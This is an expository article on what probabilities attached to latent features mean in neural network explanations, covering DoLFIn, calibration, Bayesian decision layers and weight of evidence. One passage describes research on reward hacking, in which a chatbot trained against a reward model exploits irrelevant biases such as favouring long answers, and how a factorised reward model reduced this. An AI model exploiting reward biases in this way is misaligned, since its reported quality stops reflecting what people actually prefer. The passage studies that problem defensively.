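# Probability distributions over latent features as explanations of neural network decisions

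## Latent features and the different things their probabilities can mean

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or photographs by species of bird. Between the input and the result, it computes long lists of numbers that nobody specified in advance. Some of these numbers track recognisable properties of the input, called latent features, such as a complaint that the film drags. Several research groups have tried to explain single decisions by attaching probabilities to latent features. A user might learn, for instance, that a certain word supports the class "negative" with probability 0.7. How much this tells the user depends on what the 0.7 measures, and researchers use the word "probability" for at least five different quantities.

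### How a classifier arrives at a probability

A classifier is a chain of layers. The first layer takes the input as numbers (for text, each word becomes a list of numbers), multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The results are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the last layer's output mostly matches the correct classes on a large set of labelled examples.

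*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) writes a neural network as two functions in sequence, g(h(x)). The function h turns the input x into a latent representation h(x), the activations at a chosen layer, and g turns that representation into the prediction. A latent feature is a property of the input that h(x) encodes. The network learns to encode this property during training instead of receiving it as a separate input. A latent feature with a human name, such as "black wings" or "complaint about tedium", is a concept.

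The last layer usually produces one raw score per class, and a raw score can be any number, negative ones included. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the score of class k, and K is the number of classes. Suppose a review scores 1.05 for "negative" and 0.20 for "positive". The exponentials are 2.86 and 1.22, their total is 4.08, and the softmax gives 0.70 and 0.30. Doubling both scores keeps "negative" ahead but raises its output from 0.70 to 0.85. The output therefore depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order, and only training connects that scale to anything outside the network.

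The mathematics of probability asks for rather little. In Kolmogorov's axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out, probabilities are never negative, the full set of possibilities has probability 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of B. From this follows Bayes' rule, which connects a hypothesis H with a piece of evidence E:

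P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence is seen, and P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 film reviews, 400 are negative, so the prior probability of "negative" is 0.4. The word "boring" occurs in 30% of the negative reviews (120) and 5% of the positive ones (30). Of the 150 reviews that contain the word, 120 are negative, so "boring" raises the probability of "negative" to a posterior of 0.8. If only 100 of the 1,000 reviews were negative, the same rates would give a posterior of 0.4. It is also easy to confuse the probability of a negative review given "boring" with the probability of "boring" given a negative review, which is 0.3 in both cases.

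### Explanations that convince and explanations that describe

An explanation of a classifier can be built in or post hoc. A built-in explanation uses features through which the network itself computes its prediction. For example, the text classifier in *DoLFIn* (Le and Zuidema, 2020) routes every word through a small set of latent features, and concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts and then predict the class from those alone. A post hoc explanation is computed for a finished network without changing it. One example is FLUENT, from *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026). It takes a classifier's label for a photograph of a bee, combines it with the outputs of separately trained concept detectors, and picks the best-supported rule from a list that experts wrote, such as one requiring a green head and thorax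 and no fuzzy body. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the rule does not reconstruct how the classifier reached its label.

That admission concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because a sensible-looking explanation would signal a correct answer, even though the highlights would have no connection with the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the network would not need the explanation.

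Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even built-in explanations need to be checked for faithfulness. They point to attention weights (numbers that set how much a network draws on each word), which researchers first took to be self-explanatory and later came to doubt. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation shorter than the full computation leaves something out. Measuring the degree is still an unsolved problem. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the tests' conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

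### Five readings of "feature f has probability 0.7"

Le and Zuidema use the example sentence "This film would be wonderful, if the beginning wasn't so boring". Both "wonderful" and "boring" affect the verdict, but a display that only marks them as important doesn't show which direction each one shifts it. Let f be a latent feature that people would name "complaint about tedium". The claim that f has probability 0.7 can mean any of the following.

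| Reading | What 0.7 means for the film review |
|---|---|
| Assignment probability | The network allots 70% of the word "boring" to f and 30% to other features |
| Presence probability | The chance that the review contains a complaint about tedium is 70% |
| Distribution over strength | The complaint has an estimated strength of 0.7, with some spread around it |
| Frequency over a dataset | 70% of the reviews in some collection contain such a complaint |
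| Belief held by the network | The network's activations encode a 70% probability that the reviewer found the film tedious |

DoLFIn computes assignment probabilities with a softmax over features for each word, so the shares of "boring" sum to one. The network passes on all the shares at once instead of drawing a feature at random, so a share of 0.7 for f does not mean that "boring" is assigned to f in seven readings out of ten. As a record of arithmetic, the share can be wrong only if someone misreports it. It can mislead a user who takes it for the probability that the word expresses f. "Boring" may express both tedium and dislike, and both probabilities should then be close to 1, which is impossible for shares that sum to one. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, makes the corresponding distinction for classes, whose probabilities should sum to one where exactly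 one class can be correct but need not where several can.

Presence probabilities need not sum to 1, so a review can have 0.9 for praise and 0.7 for tedium. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define such a probability as P(C = 1 | x), the probability that input x is an instance of the concept. Their example is an object that is red with probability 0.9. A single review cannot refute a presence probability, because the complaint is either there or not. Checking it requires many cases. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, explain that if a yes-or-no classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the cases to which it gives 0.8 are positive. They add that modern classifiers often fail this check. (Their "post-hoc calibration" means correcting a finished model's output probabilities, not explaining the model.) *Softmax is not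 Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects similar warnings from a decade of research, including that softmax outputs can be highly overconfident on inputs unlike the training data.

*Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that even perfect calibration is a guarantee about a group, and does not identify which 30% of the cases at 0.7 will fail. A detector that gave every review the overall rate of tedium complaints would be calibrated but useless. Calibration also requires someone to decide, case by case, whether the feature is present. For an unnamed latent feature that nobody can describe, there may be no fact about its presence apart from the network's own activations.

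Some features are matters of degree. A review can complain mildly or at length, so Kůr and colleagues allow a concept's value to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A value of 0.7 may therefore be a strength rather than a probability. Probability enters when a method supplies a distribution over the strength. For a concept such as "red intensity", Barbiero and colleagues suggest a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Two Beta distributions with the same mean of 0.7 can differ in their spread, which is the feature uncertainty. One with parameters 7 and 3 has 90% of its probability between about 0.45 and 0.90, while one with parameters 70 and 30 has 90% between about 0.62 and 0.77. The distributions are wrong if, over many reviews, their 90% intervals contain the true strength much more or much less than 90% of the time.

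A presence probability has no separate spread of this kind. A yes-or-no concept with probability c has variance c(1 − c), so a probability of 0.7 always gives a variance of 0.21. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) compares the two measures on sample images and reports that a model with a learned distribution for each concept often showed low uncertainty where the concept was hard to make out. Checking a strength also requires a scale, which human ratings could provide for tedium. Activation size is a weaker candidate, at least for features from sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that break activations down into many features, few of them active at once. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) cautions that nobody yet understands well what activation size measures for such features.

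The same work gives a clear example of the frequency reading. It records whether a concept appears in each text, then averages these records over a population to get the probability that a text from that population contains the concept. Frequencies can also link features to classes. Le and Zuidema take the texts in which a feature is active and count how many the network puts in each class. A frequency can be wrong because of miscounting, because the sample is small (a count of 70 out of 100 reviews has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way), or because it is applied to a different population, as when a rate counted in newspaper critics' reviews is applied to those of teenagers on a film forum. It also does not show whether this particular review contains the complaint. FLUENT uses both a detector's score for the photograph at hand and rates counted over a dataset, such as how common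 a concept is and how often its detector errs.

"Belief" in the last reading is a technical term for a probability distribution encoded in the network's own activations. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, constructed a case in which the correct distribution is known. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, occasionally switching between them by a fixed random rule. A small network then learned from this text alone. An ideal observer who knows the switching rule and the language model's word probabilities can apply Bayes' rule after each token (a word or piece of a word) to compute the exact posterior over the eight directions. A linear formula applied to the small network's activations recovered about half of the variation in that posterior (R² = 0.49). The formula's top guess was the active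 direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

A belief in this sense can depart from the ideal posterior, but it is harder to detect when the network doesn't hold the belief at all. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that an internal state can carry information without being a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that the state should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subject matters, and that the network should use it to produce its output. They cite their own earlier test of probes, small models that other researchers had trained to tell true sentences from false ones using a language model's activations. The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% when the test included negated sentences. They had evidently learned to detect something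 that coincided with truth in the original sentences. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) describes a related problem in the language model Gemma-2-9B, where groups of features can form the geometric shape that a belief would have even though their joint position predicts nothing beyond what single features predict.

### Why rescaling is not enough

Numbers can satisfy Kolmogorov's axioms without being meaningful probabilities. For example, "wonderful" has nine letters and "boring" has six, and dividing each count by the total of fifteen gives 0.6 and 0.4, which satisfy the axioms. Squaring the counts first gives 0.69 and 0.31, which also satisfy them. Neither pair describes how a network divides a word among features, how likely or how strong a complaint is, how many reviews contain one, or what any activation encodes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy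 gives the examples of normalised mass and length, which obey the axioms although nobody seriously takes them for probabilities.

Even in careful work, scores can sum to one without being posterior probabilities. FLUENT weights each expert rule using the classifier's label, the detector outputs for the concepts in that rule, and the measured error rates of both. It then divides each weight by the total, so the rules' "confidences" sum to one. Although every input is a probability estimate, Mirhaji and colleagues say that the results are not posterior probabilities, because a rule with two concepts draws on a different subset of the evidence from a rule with four. Each extra concept a rule requires also multiplies its weight by a factor no greater than one, which tends to favour short rules. The confidences are shares of a total score and can still rank rules usefully. Le and Zuidema similarly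 warn that normalising the scores from other explanation methods does not make those scores faithful to the network.

There are therefore three questions to ask about any probability in an explanation. Is it well defined, meaning that the explanation states which event, quantity or population it refers to? Is it accurate when checked against what it refers to? Does the network use it to reach its decision? The answers can differ. If someone attached a well-calibrated tedium detector to a classifier that relies on the length of the review, the detector's 0.7 would be well defined and accurate but would not affect the classification. If a classifier instead used a badly calibrated 0.7 directly in its score for "negative", the probability would affect the decision but be inaccurate.

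## DoLFIn: from words to latent features to classes

Le and Zuidema presented DoLFIn ("Distributions over Latent Features for Interpretability") at the computational linguistics conference COLING in December 2020. Its explanations combine the assignment probabilities, which the network already computes to classify a text, with counts of the network's predictions over many texts.

### How the network reaches a class

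An encoder first turns each word w of a text s into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word and its context. Le and Zuidema built one encoder with a convolutional network (CNN), which combines each word with its near neighbours, and one with a BiLSTM, which processes the text forwards and backwards. The vector for "wonderful" can therefore differ between "This film would be wonderful, if …" and "a wonderful film".

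The network computes a score for every feature from each word's vector. A softmax over the features turns these scores into the word's assignment probabilities, p(f | w, s). These probabilities sum to 1 for every word, whether it is "the" or "wonderful". Attention usually applies softmax across the words instead, so a fixed total weight is divided among them.

The network then adds up what each feature receives from all the words and cuts the total off at 1:

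r_j = min(1, sum over all words w of p(f_j | w, s))

The capped sum r only loosely resembles the probability that a feature is present in the text. If ten words each assign 0.1 to the same feature, r = 1. But if 0.1 were the probability that each word expressed the feature, and the words were independent, the probability that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. The capped sum is the highest value this probability could take under any dependence between the words. Longer texts also tend to produce higher values of r. Each word distributes a total of 1 across the features, so in a twenty-word text with ten features, the average sum before capping is 2. Unless the words concentrate on a few features, most features in such a text end up at or near 1.

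Each feature also has a vector of its own, f_j, which training sets and which is the same for every text. The network multiplies each feature's vector by its r value, adds up the results and replaces negative entries with zero, an operation called ReLU:

text vector = ReLU(r_1 f_1 + r_2 f_2 + … + r_m f_m)

A classifier turns the text vector into class probabilities.

Because the feature vectors never change after training, two texts with the same r values must receive the same class probabilities, however different their words are. With ten features, the classifier receives only ten numbers between 0 and 1 for each film review. No post hoc explanation provides such a guarantee, but it does not extend to single words. The encoder has already mixed each word with its surroundings, so the shares recorded for "wonderful" may depend a good deal on "would be" and "if".

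### From shares to support

To connect features with classes, Le and Zuidema run the trained network on the development set, a collection of labelled texts kept out of training. They count a feature as "on" in a text if its r value exceeds 0.5. The posterior support q(c | f) is then the proportion of these texts that the network assigns to class c. A word's support for a class is the average of these proportions, weighted by the word's shares:

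q(c | w, s) = sum over all features f of q(c | f) × p(f | w, s)

A hypothetical sentiment classifier has two features. Feature 1 is on in 80 texts, of which the network classifies 60 as positive, so q(positive | f_1) is 0.75. Feature 2 is on in 50 texts, of which the network classifies 10 as positive, so q(positive | f_2) is 0.20.

| Word | Share for feature 1 | Share for feature 2 | Support for "positive" |
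|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.695 |
| "boring" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.31 |

The support of "boring" for "negative" is the remainder, 0.69. The two words now mainly support opposite classes. Le and Zuidema present this distinction as DoLFIn's advantage over attention and over saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that affect the output most.

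The formula resembles the law of total probability. Written in full, and assuming that exactly one feature applies to the word, that law would be:

P(c | w, s) = sum over all features f of P(c | f, w, s) × P(f | w, s)

DoLFIn replaces P(c | f, w, s) with q(c | f), which drops everything about the text except the feature. The substitution would be exact if, given the feature, the class probabilities did not depend on the rest of the text. DoLFIn's classifier combines all the features, so the architecture gives no reason to expect this.

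If we draw a feature at random according to the shares of "wonderful", and then draw at random one of the development texts in which that feature is on, the probability that the network called that text positive is 0.695. Anyone with the network and the texts can check this number. As an estimate for texts in general, it has a sampling error, since the counts of 60 in 80 and 10 in 50 have 95% margins of about 0.09 and 0.11. It also mostly describes other texts, because only the shares come from the sentence that the user wants explained.

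The counts use the network's predictions instead of the true labels, so if the network mistakes ten sarcastic reviews for praise, all ten count as positive. This is the right choice because the aim is to explain the network, including its errors. The cut-off is crude, since a text with an r value of 0.51 counts as much as one with 1, while a text with 0.49 does not count. A weighted average also stays within the range of the numbers it averages, so in the example every word's support for "positive" lies between 0.20 and 0.75, even if a single word determines the prediction. Whether 0.695 indicates support depends on how often the network predicts "positive" overall.

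### Why the word scores do not add up to the decision

No rule can combine DoLFIn's word scores into the network's output, as the following calculation shows. Suppose a review consists only of "wonderful" and "boring", with the shares given above. Feature 1 receives 1.1, which is capped at 1, and feature 2 receives 0.9. Suppose also that feature 1 has the vector (1, 0) and feature 2 has the vector (0, 1.5). The classifier uses the first entry of the text vector as its score for "positive" and the second as its score for "negative". The scores are then 1 and 1.35, and a softmax gives "positive" a probability of 0.41.

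Tripling both feature vectors changes the scores to 3 and 4.05 and lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.26. The highest-scoring class in every text stays the same, so the counts and the word scores of 0.695 and 0.31 don't change. The same word scores therefore go with two different outputs. They also don't determine the class, since their average is 0.50 even though the network clearly favours "negative" after the tripling.

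The word scores are also a poor guide to the effect of deleting a word. If "wonderful" and "delightful" each contribute 0.9 to feature 1, its total is 1.8 and its r value is 1. Without "delightful", the r value would be 0.9, assuming the encoder's representation of the remaining words doesn't change. The deletion halves the feature's total but reduces the value that reaches the classifier by only a tenth.

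DoLFIn's explanations combine two kinds of numbers. The assignment probabilities are part of the forward computation from input to class, so changing them can change the result. The posterior support is a tally that Le and Zuidema make after training, and the network does not use it to reach its decisions.

### Experiments on three datasets

Le and Zuidema tested DoLFIn on three standard datasets, with five training runs on each. TREC contains questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for, SST2 contains sentences from film reviews marked positive or negative, and AG-news contains news items on four topics. The networks had 20 features for TREC, 10 for SST2 and 100 for AG-news. Le and Zuidema compared the convolutional version with an ordinary CNN classifier and the BiLSTM version with an ordinary BiLSTM classifier. They report that DoLFIn slightly outperformed these baselines on SST2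 and AG-news, but they do not claim this for TREC in their abstract.

The comparison supports only the conclusion that routing a decision through latent features need not reduce accuracy relative to networks of the same type. CNNs and BiLSTMs were already classical methods in 2020, and Le and Zuidema did not include a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa, which learns from a large body of general text before it is trained for a particular task. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) later made that comparison in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They added a layer of named concepts to RoBERTa and reached 94.1% on SST2 and 94.5% on AG-news, against 94.6% and 95.1% for RoBERTa without the layer.

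*Gated Concept Adapters*, by Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), is closer to DoLFIn because its features also start out without names. Their network extracts features from several layers of a pretrained model and predicts the class from those features alone. On AG-news it reached 94.4% when they trained everything together, compared with 94.8% for plain RoBERTa. A second version, which added the features to a RoBERTa model already trained for the task and then frozen, reached 95.1%.

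The same design reduced performance more on GoEmotions, a harder task in which a text can have any of 28 labels, many of them overlapping. Ranjbar and colleagues measured macro-F1, a score that balances missed labels against false ones and gives every label equal weight. Plain RoBERTa scored 0.523, the jointly trained feature model 0.459 and the frozen version 0.509. Scores fell mainly on rare emotions. DoLFIn was tested on three datasets with six, two and four classes, so the evidence that it avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from tasks where a few features can largely separate the classes.

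### What the TREC features stood for

TREC's six broad classes are abbreviations (ABBR), entities, descriptions, human beings, locations and numbers. The copy published as *TREC QC* lists "How many Community Chest cards are there in Monopoly ?" under numbers and "What does the abbreviation AIDS stand for ?" under abbreviations. Le and Zuidema found that three classes shared one feature, f9, and that no feature stood for ABBR. The features therefore did not merely restate the output, as they would have if DoLFIn had learned one feature for each class.

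Questions of different types can have wording in common, so a shared feature is not a defect in itself, but it limits what a user can learn from the explanation. A word assigned almost entirely to f9 has nearly the same support values as f9, divided among the three classes. The network may then use other features to separate the classes, and the word's score will not show how.

The missing ABBR feature also limits how strongly any word can support ABBR, because a word's support for a class can never exceed the highest support that any single feature gives to that class. If the highest value for ABBR were 0.2, "abbreviation" in the question about AIDS could score no more than 0.2 for ABBR, even if the network classified the question correctly and with high confidence. The classifier can recognise a class from a combination of features that each usually accompany other classes, but the formula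 takes the features one at a time. ABBR is also by far the rarest class in TREC, so reserving a feature for it would do little to improve the network's overall performance in training. The losses that Ranjbar and colleagues found on rare emotions fit the same pattern.

Le and Zuidema illustrate the method with coloured sentences and state in a footnote that they hand-picked an example. The main text contains no user study and no ablation, in which they would switch off a feature and observe the output. The experiments therefore show that the classifier works and that some of its features make sense to a reader, but not how often the explanations of unselected texts make sense or whether they help anyone predict what the network will do.

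Both of the later designs fill part of this gap. Ranjbar and colleagues check their unnamed features by removing them. They also compute support within the network itself. The score for a class is a weighted sum of feature values, so the contribution of one feature at one layer is

support = layer weight × feature value × class weight

The sum of these contributions over all features and layers, plus a constant for the class, is exactly the score that enters the softmax. DoLFIn's word scores do not add up to that score. However, the contributions are not probabilities, because they can be negative and have no upper limit, and they belong to features instead of words. They also hold only for the layer weights of the given text, because the network calculates those weights from the features, and removing a feature can change them.

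In one task, Sun and colleagues showed raters a concept and the texts that activated it most, and asked them to score the match from 1 to 5. In another, raters compared explanations from two models for the same text. Ratings for the concept model were on average 1.5 times as high as those for earlier work. Sun and colleagues call this an evaluation of faithfulness, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction it measures plausibility.

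### Features with a spread: the Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer

DoLFIn gives each text one fixed set of shares, without measuring their uncertainty. A later design, presented in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025), treats the features themselves as random quantities. It keeps most of a network and replaces the decision layer, the last step, which combines the features into class scores. In an ordinary image classifier, this layer can apply millions of weights to thousands of features, too many for anyone to inspect.

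The new layer describes each input by a list of feature strengths, θ, and all inputs share a table of weights, Φ, with one row per feature and one column per class. Neither may contain negative numbers. Multiplying them gives one value per class:

value of class c = sum over all features k of θ_k × Φ_kc

These values determine a categorical distribution (one probability per class), and the model treats the label as a random draw from it. Suppose a photograph has strengths of 2.0 for one feature and 0.5 for another. If the features' weights for "wine bottle" are 0.6 and 0.2, that class gets a value of 2.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.3. If their weights for "wine glass" are 0.1 and 0.9, that class gets 2.0 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65.

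According to the conference slides for *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-Negative Decision Layer*, the ban on negative numbers is meant to keep features from cancelling one another out. In an ordinary layer, one feature might add 5.0 to a class's score and another subtract 4.8, so a user who saw only the first would badly overrate it. With the ban, evidence against a class can only take the form of evidence for other classes, which lowers the first class's probability because the probabilities sum to one. To see why a photograph is probably not a wine glass, for example, a user has to look at the support for "wine bottle".

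Both θ and Φ have gamma distributions as priors. A gamma distribution covers only positive numbers, and with a suitable setting it places most of its probability close to zero and leaves a long tail. This encodes the expectation that most features are nearly absent from any one image while a few are strong. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so the layer approximates it with Weibull distributions, which also cover only positive numbers and have a shape k and a scale λ. For each image the network outputs the shape and scale of every feature strength. Training rewards correct labels and penalises distance from the prior, which for these two families has an exact formula:

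KL = γα/k − α log λ + log k + βλΓ(1 + 1/k) − γ − 1 − α log β + log Γ(α)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The gamma prior has parameters α and β, γ is Euler's constant (about 0.577), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If k, λ, α and β are all 1, the two distributions are the same exponential curve, so the formula correctly gives zero.

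The shape k controls how uncertain a feature's strength is. At k = 1 the standard deviation of the strength equals its mean, so the strength is very uncertain. At k = 10 the standard deviation is about 12% of the mean. As k approaches infinity, the standard deviation approaches zero and the layer becomes non-negative matrix factorisation, an older technique that approximates a table of numbers by the product of two non-negative tables. The probabilities in this design describe how strong a feature might be, whereas DoLFIn's describe how a word is shared among features.

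The 2025 paper's evaluation also addresses questions that Le and Zuidema left open. Besides accuracy, it reports PAvPU, the proportion of cases in which the model is either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. It measures sparsity, meaning how few weights the decision layer needs, and SEPIN@k, which estimates how much information each of the k best features carries about the input that the other features do not. It also visualizes what single features respond to, using LIME, a post hoc method that hides parts of an image to find out which ones matter.

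According to the slides, the layer was more accurate than other sparse decision layers with the same number of remaining weights. To prune it, the method subtracts a threshold from every weight and sets negative results to zero, so a threshold of 0.05 removes a weight of 0.03 and reduces one of 0.80 to 0.75. Accuracy fell as uncertainty rose, and the most uncertain images were often on the border between two classes, such as a wine bottle that the network classified as a wine glass. The pictured features matched the meaning of the correct labels more closely than the baseline networks' features did.

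These results support the claim that the uncertainty is informative about the final decision, but they are weaker evidence about the uncertainty of a single feature. PAvPU compares the model's certainty with whether its label was right, but there is no known true value of θ to compare with a feature's distribution. PAvPU also rewards accuracy alone, so a model that is always certain and right 95% of the time scores 0.95. SEPIN@k can show that features carry separate information, but not that a person can interpret them.

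In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) applied the factorisation to reward models. These are networks that score a chatbot's answers and learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, and it can exploit any irrelevant bias in the reward model, such as a bias towards long answers. In their model, the score is r = θᵀΦ, where θ contains the strength of each factor in the answer and Φ contains one global weight per factor. Each strength is multiplied by its weight, and the results are added up. The probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r_1 − r_2), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The spread of θ represents ambiguity in a particular answer, and the spread of Φ represents doubt about how much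 a factor matters in general.

The test for length bias used pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score was 0.488 for a standard reward model and 0.123 for the factorised one, although the latter had received no instruction to disregard length. Duan and colleagues also examined how the two parts of the product interact. In 64.9% of the test pairs, the factor strengths already favoured the better answer and the global weights widened its lead. In another 25.5%, the strengths alone would have ranked the pair wrongly, but weights close to zero suppressed the misleading factors. Unlike DoLFIn's q(c | f), these global weights enter the score directly, so a near-zero weight guarantees that the factor has almost no influence on it.

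The meaning of the factors is less certain. After training, Duan and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 describe the most heavily weighted factors from the answers associated with them. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of chatbot answers, preferring the newly trained chatbot's in 51% of judgements and the original's in 31%. They judged the quality of the answers, so their judgements do not show whether GPT-5's descriptions fit the factors.

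## What it means for a feature to support a decision

DoLFIn's posterior support, q(c | f), is the share of texts containing feature f that the network assigns to class c. This share can be high even when the feature counts against the class. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 film reviews as positive. A latent feature that people would name "mentions the running time" is present in 200 of the reviews, and the network classifies 170 of those as positive. The posterior support is 170/200, or 0.85. But the network classifies 90% of all reviews as positive, so learning that a review mentions the running time should make a user slightly less confident that the network will classify it as positive.

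The phrase "f supports c with probability 0.85" conflates the probability of the class given the feature with how much the feature changes the odds of the class. Weight of evidence measures that change.

### Deriving the weight of evidence

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. If we apply Bayes' rule to a hypothesis h and to its negation, and divide the first result by the second, the probability of the evidence e cancels out. Writing O for odds, this leaves

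O(h | e) = O(h) × P(e | h) / P(e | not h)

The weight of evidence, W, is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. It has two equivalent forms:

W = log O(h | e) − log O(h) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

In the running-time example, h is "the network classifies the review as positive". The first form gives log(0.85/0.15) − log(0.90/0.10) = 1.735 − 2.197, or about −0.46. For the second form, the feature is present in 170 of the 900 positive reviews (18.9%) and 30 of the 100 negative ones (30%). This gives log(0.189/0.30), which is also about −0.46. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. A weight of −0.46 nats multiplies the odds by 0.63, reducing them from 9 to about 5.7.

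The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a network assigns 2% of all questions to the rare class "abbreviation", but 20% of the questions that contain a certain feature. The posterior support is only 0.2, yet the feature multiplies the odds of the class by about 12, a weight of 2.5. As a rule of thumb, a tutorial in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) treats weights below 1.15 as not worth mentioning, those up to 2.3 as substantial, those up to 4.61 as strong, and higher ones as decisive. On this scale, the rare-class feature is strong evidence for "abbreviation", and the running-time feature is negligible evidence against "positive".

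When there are two classes, weight of evidence does not depend on the prior. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, "boring" was six times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, so its weight for "negative" is log 6, or 1.79, whatever the prior.

I. J. Good (1950) gave the idea of weighing evidence this quantitative form in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. In *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, Halpern and Pucella (2003) use an example to show why it is useful to separate evidence from the prior. A coin that is either fair or double-headed lands heads 100 times in a row. Nobody can compute the probability that it is double-headed without knowing how it was chosen. But 100 heads in a row are 2^100 times as likely with a double-headed coin as with a fair one, which is overwhelming evidence that the coin is double-headed, whatever the prior.

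### How evidence adds up

If features are independent within each class, their weights add up. *Naive Bayes* classifiers make this assumption, and *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) writes their log odds as the prior log odds plus one term per feature. Suppose 40% of reviews are negative, and "wonderful" occurs in 5% of negative reviews and 25% of positive ones. Its weight for "negative" is then −1.61. For a review with both "boring" and "wonderful", the log odds of "negative" are −0.41 + 1.79 − 1.61 = −0.22, a probability of 0.44. Unlike DoLFIn's word scores, these terms determine the classifier's output.

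Features are rarely independent. Reviewers who write "boring" are also more likely to write "tedious", so the second word partly repeats the first. The general rule is

W(h : e1 and e2) = W(h : e1) + W(h : e2 given e1)

The last term compares how often e2 occurs among cases that already contain e1. Suppose "boring" occurs in 30% of negative and 5% of positive reviews, "tedious" in 28% and 7%, and both words in 24% and 3%. The pair multiplies the odds of "negative" by 8, so its total weight is 2.08, but each word's share of that weight depends on which word is counted first.

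| Calculation | "boring" | "tedious" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "boring" first | 1.79 | 0.29 | 2.08 |
| "tedious" first | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Average of both orders | 1.24 | 0.84 | 2.08 |
| Each word on its own | 1.79 | 1.39 | 3.18 |

Adding the words' separate weights counts the shared information twice and multiplies the odds by 24 instead of 8. Averaging each word's weight over all the orders in which the words can be added gives its Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The Shapley values add up to the correct total, but the number of calculations grows quickly with the number of features. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) needed 62 additional regressions to divide the evidence among just six groups of features in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*.

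Another option is to measure what a feature adds when all the other features are already known. If applicants with otherwise identical credit records default 10% of the time, and information about credit cards raises this to 20% for one applicant, the weight is log 2.25, or 0.81. Weights measured this way need not add up to the total either. If two features are exact duplicates, each gets a weight of zero because it adds nothing once the other is known, even if the information they share is decisive.

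Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much this matters in five simulations of 300,000 credit records each, where they could compute the true weights. For declined applicants, the last-place weights summed to between 0.74 and 0.88 on average, compared with total evidence of 1.39 to 1.58. Ordinary weights, which ignore the rest of the record, could even have the wrong sign. The simulation made a young credit file less risky for applicants who used much of their credit limit. Among records where the age of the file mattered noticeably, the ordinary weight had the correct sign in only 28% of cases, while the best estimate that took the other features into account had it in 99%. The researchers built this interaction into the simulation deliberately, so the 28% does not show how often such errors occur in real data.

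### Why "not bad" defeats scores for single words

Some evidence belongs to a combination and to none of its parts. Consider the phrases "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". Suppose a classifier starts with a score b, adds a fixed number for each word, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. To classify all four phrases correctly, it needs:

- b + good > 0
- b + not + bad > 0
- b + bad < 0
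- b + not + good < 0

Adding the first two lines gives 2b + good + bad + not > 0. Adding the last two gives 2b + good + bad + not < 0. They cannot both be true, so no set of fixed word scores works, however someone calculates them.

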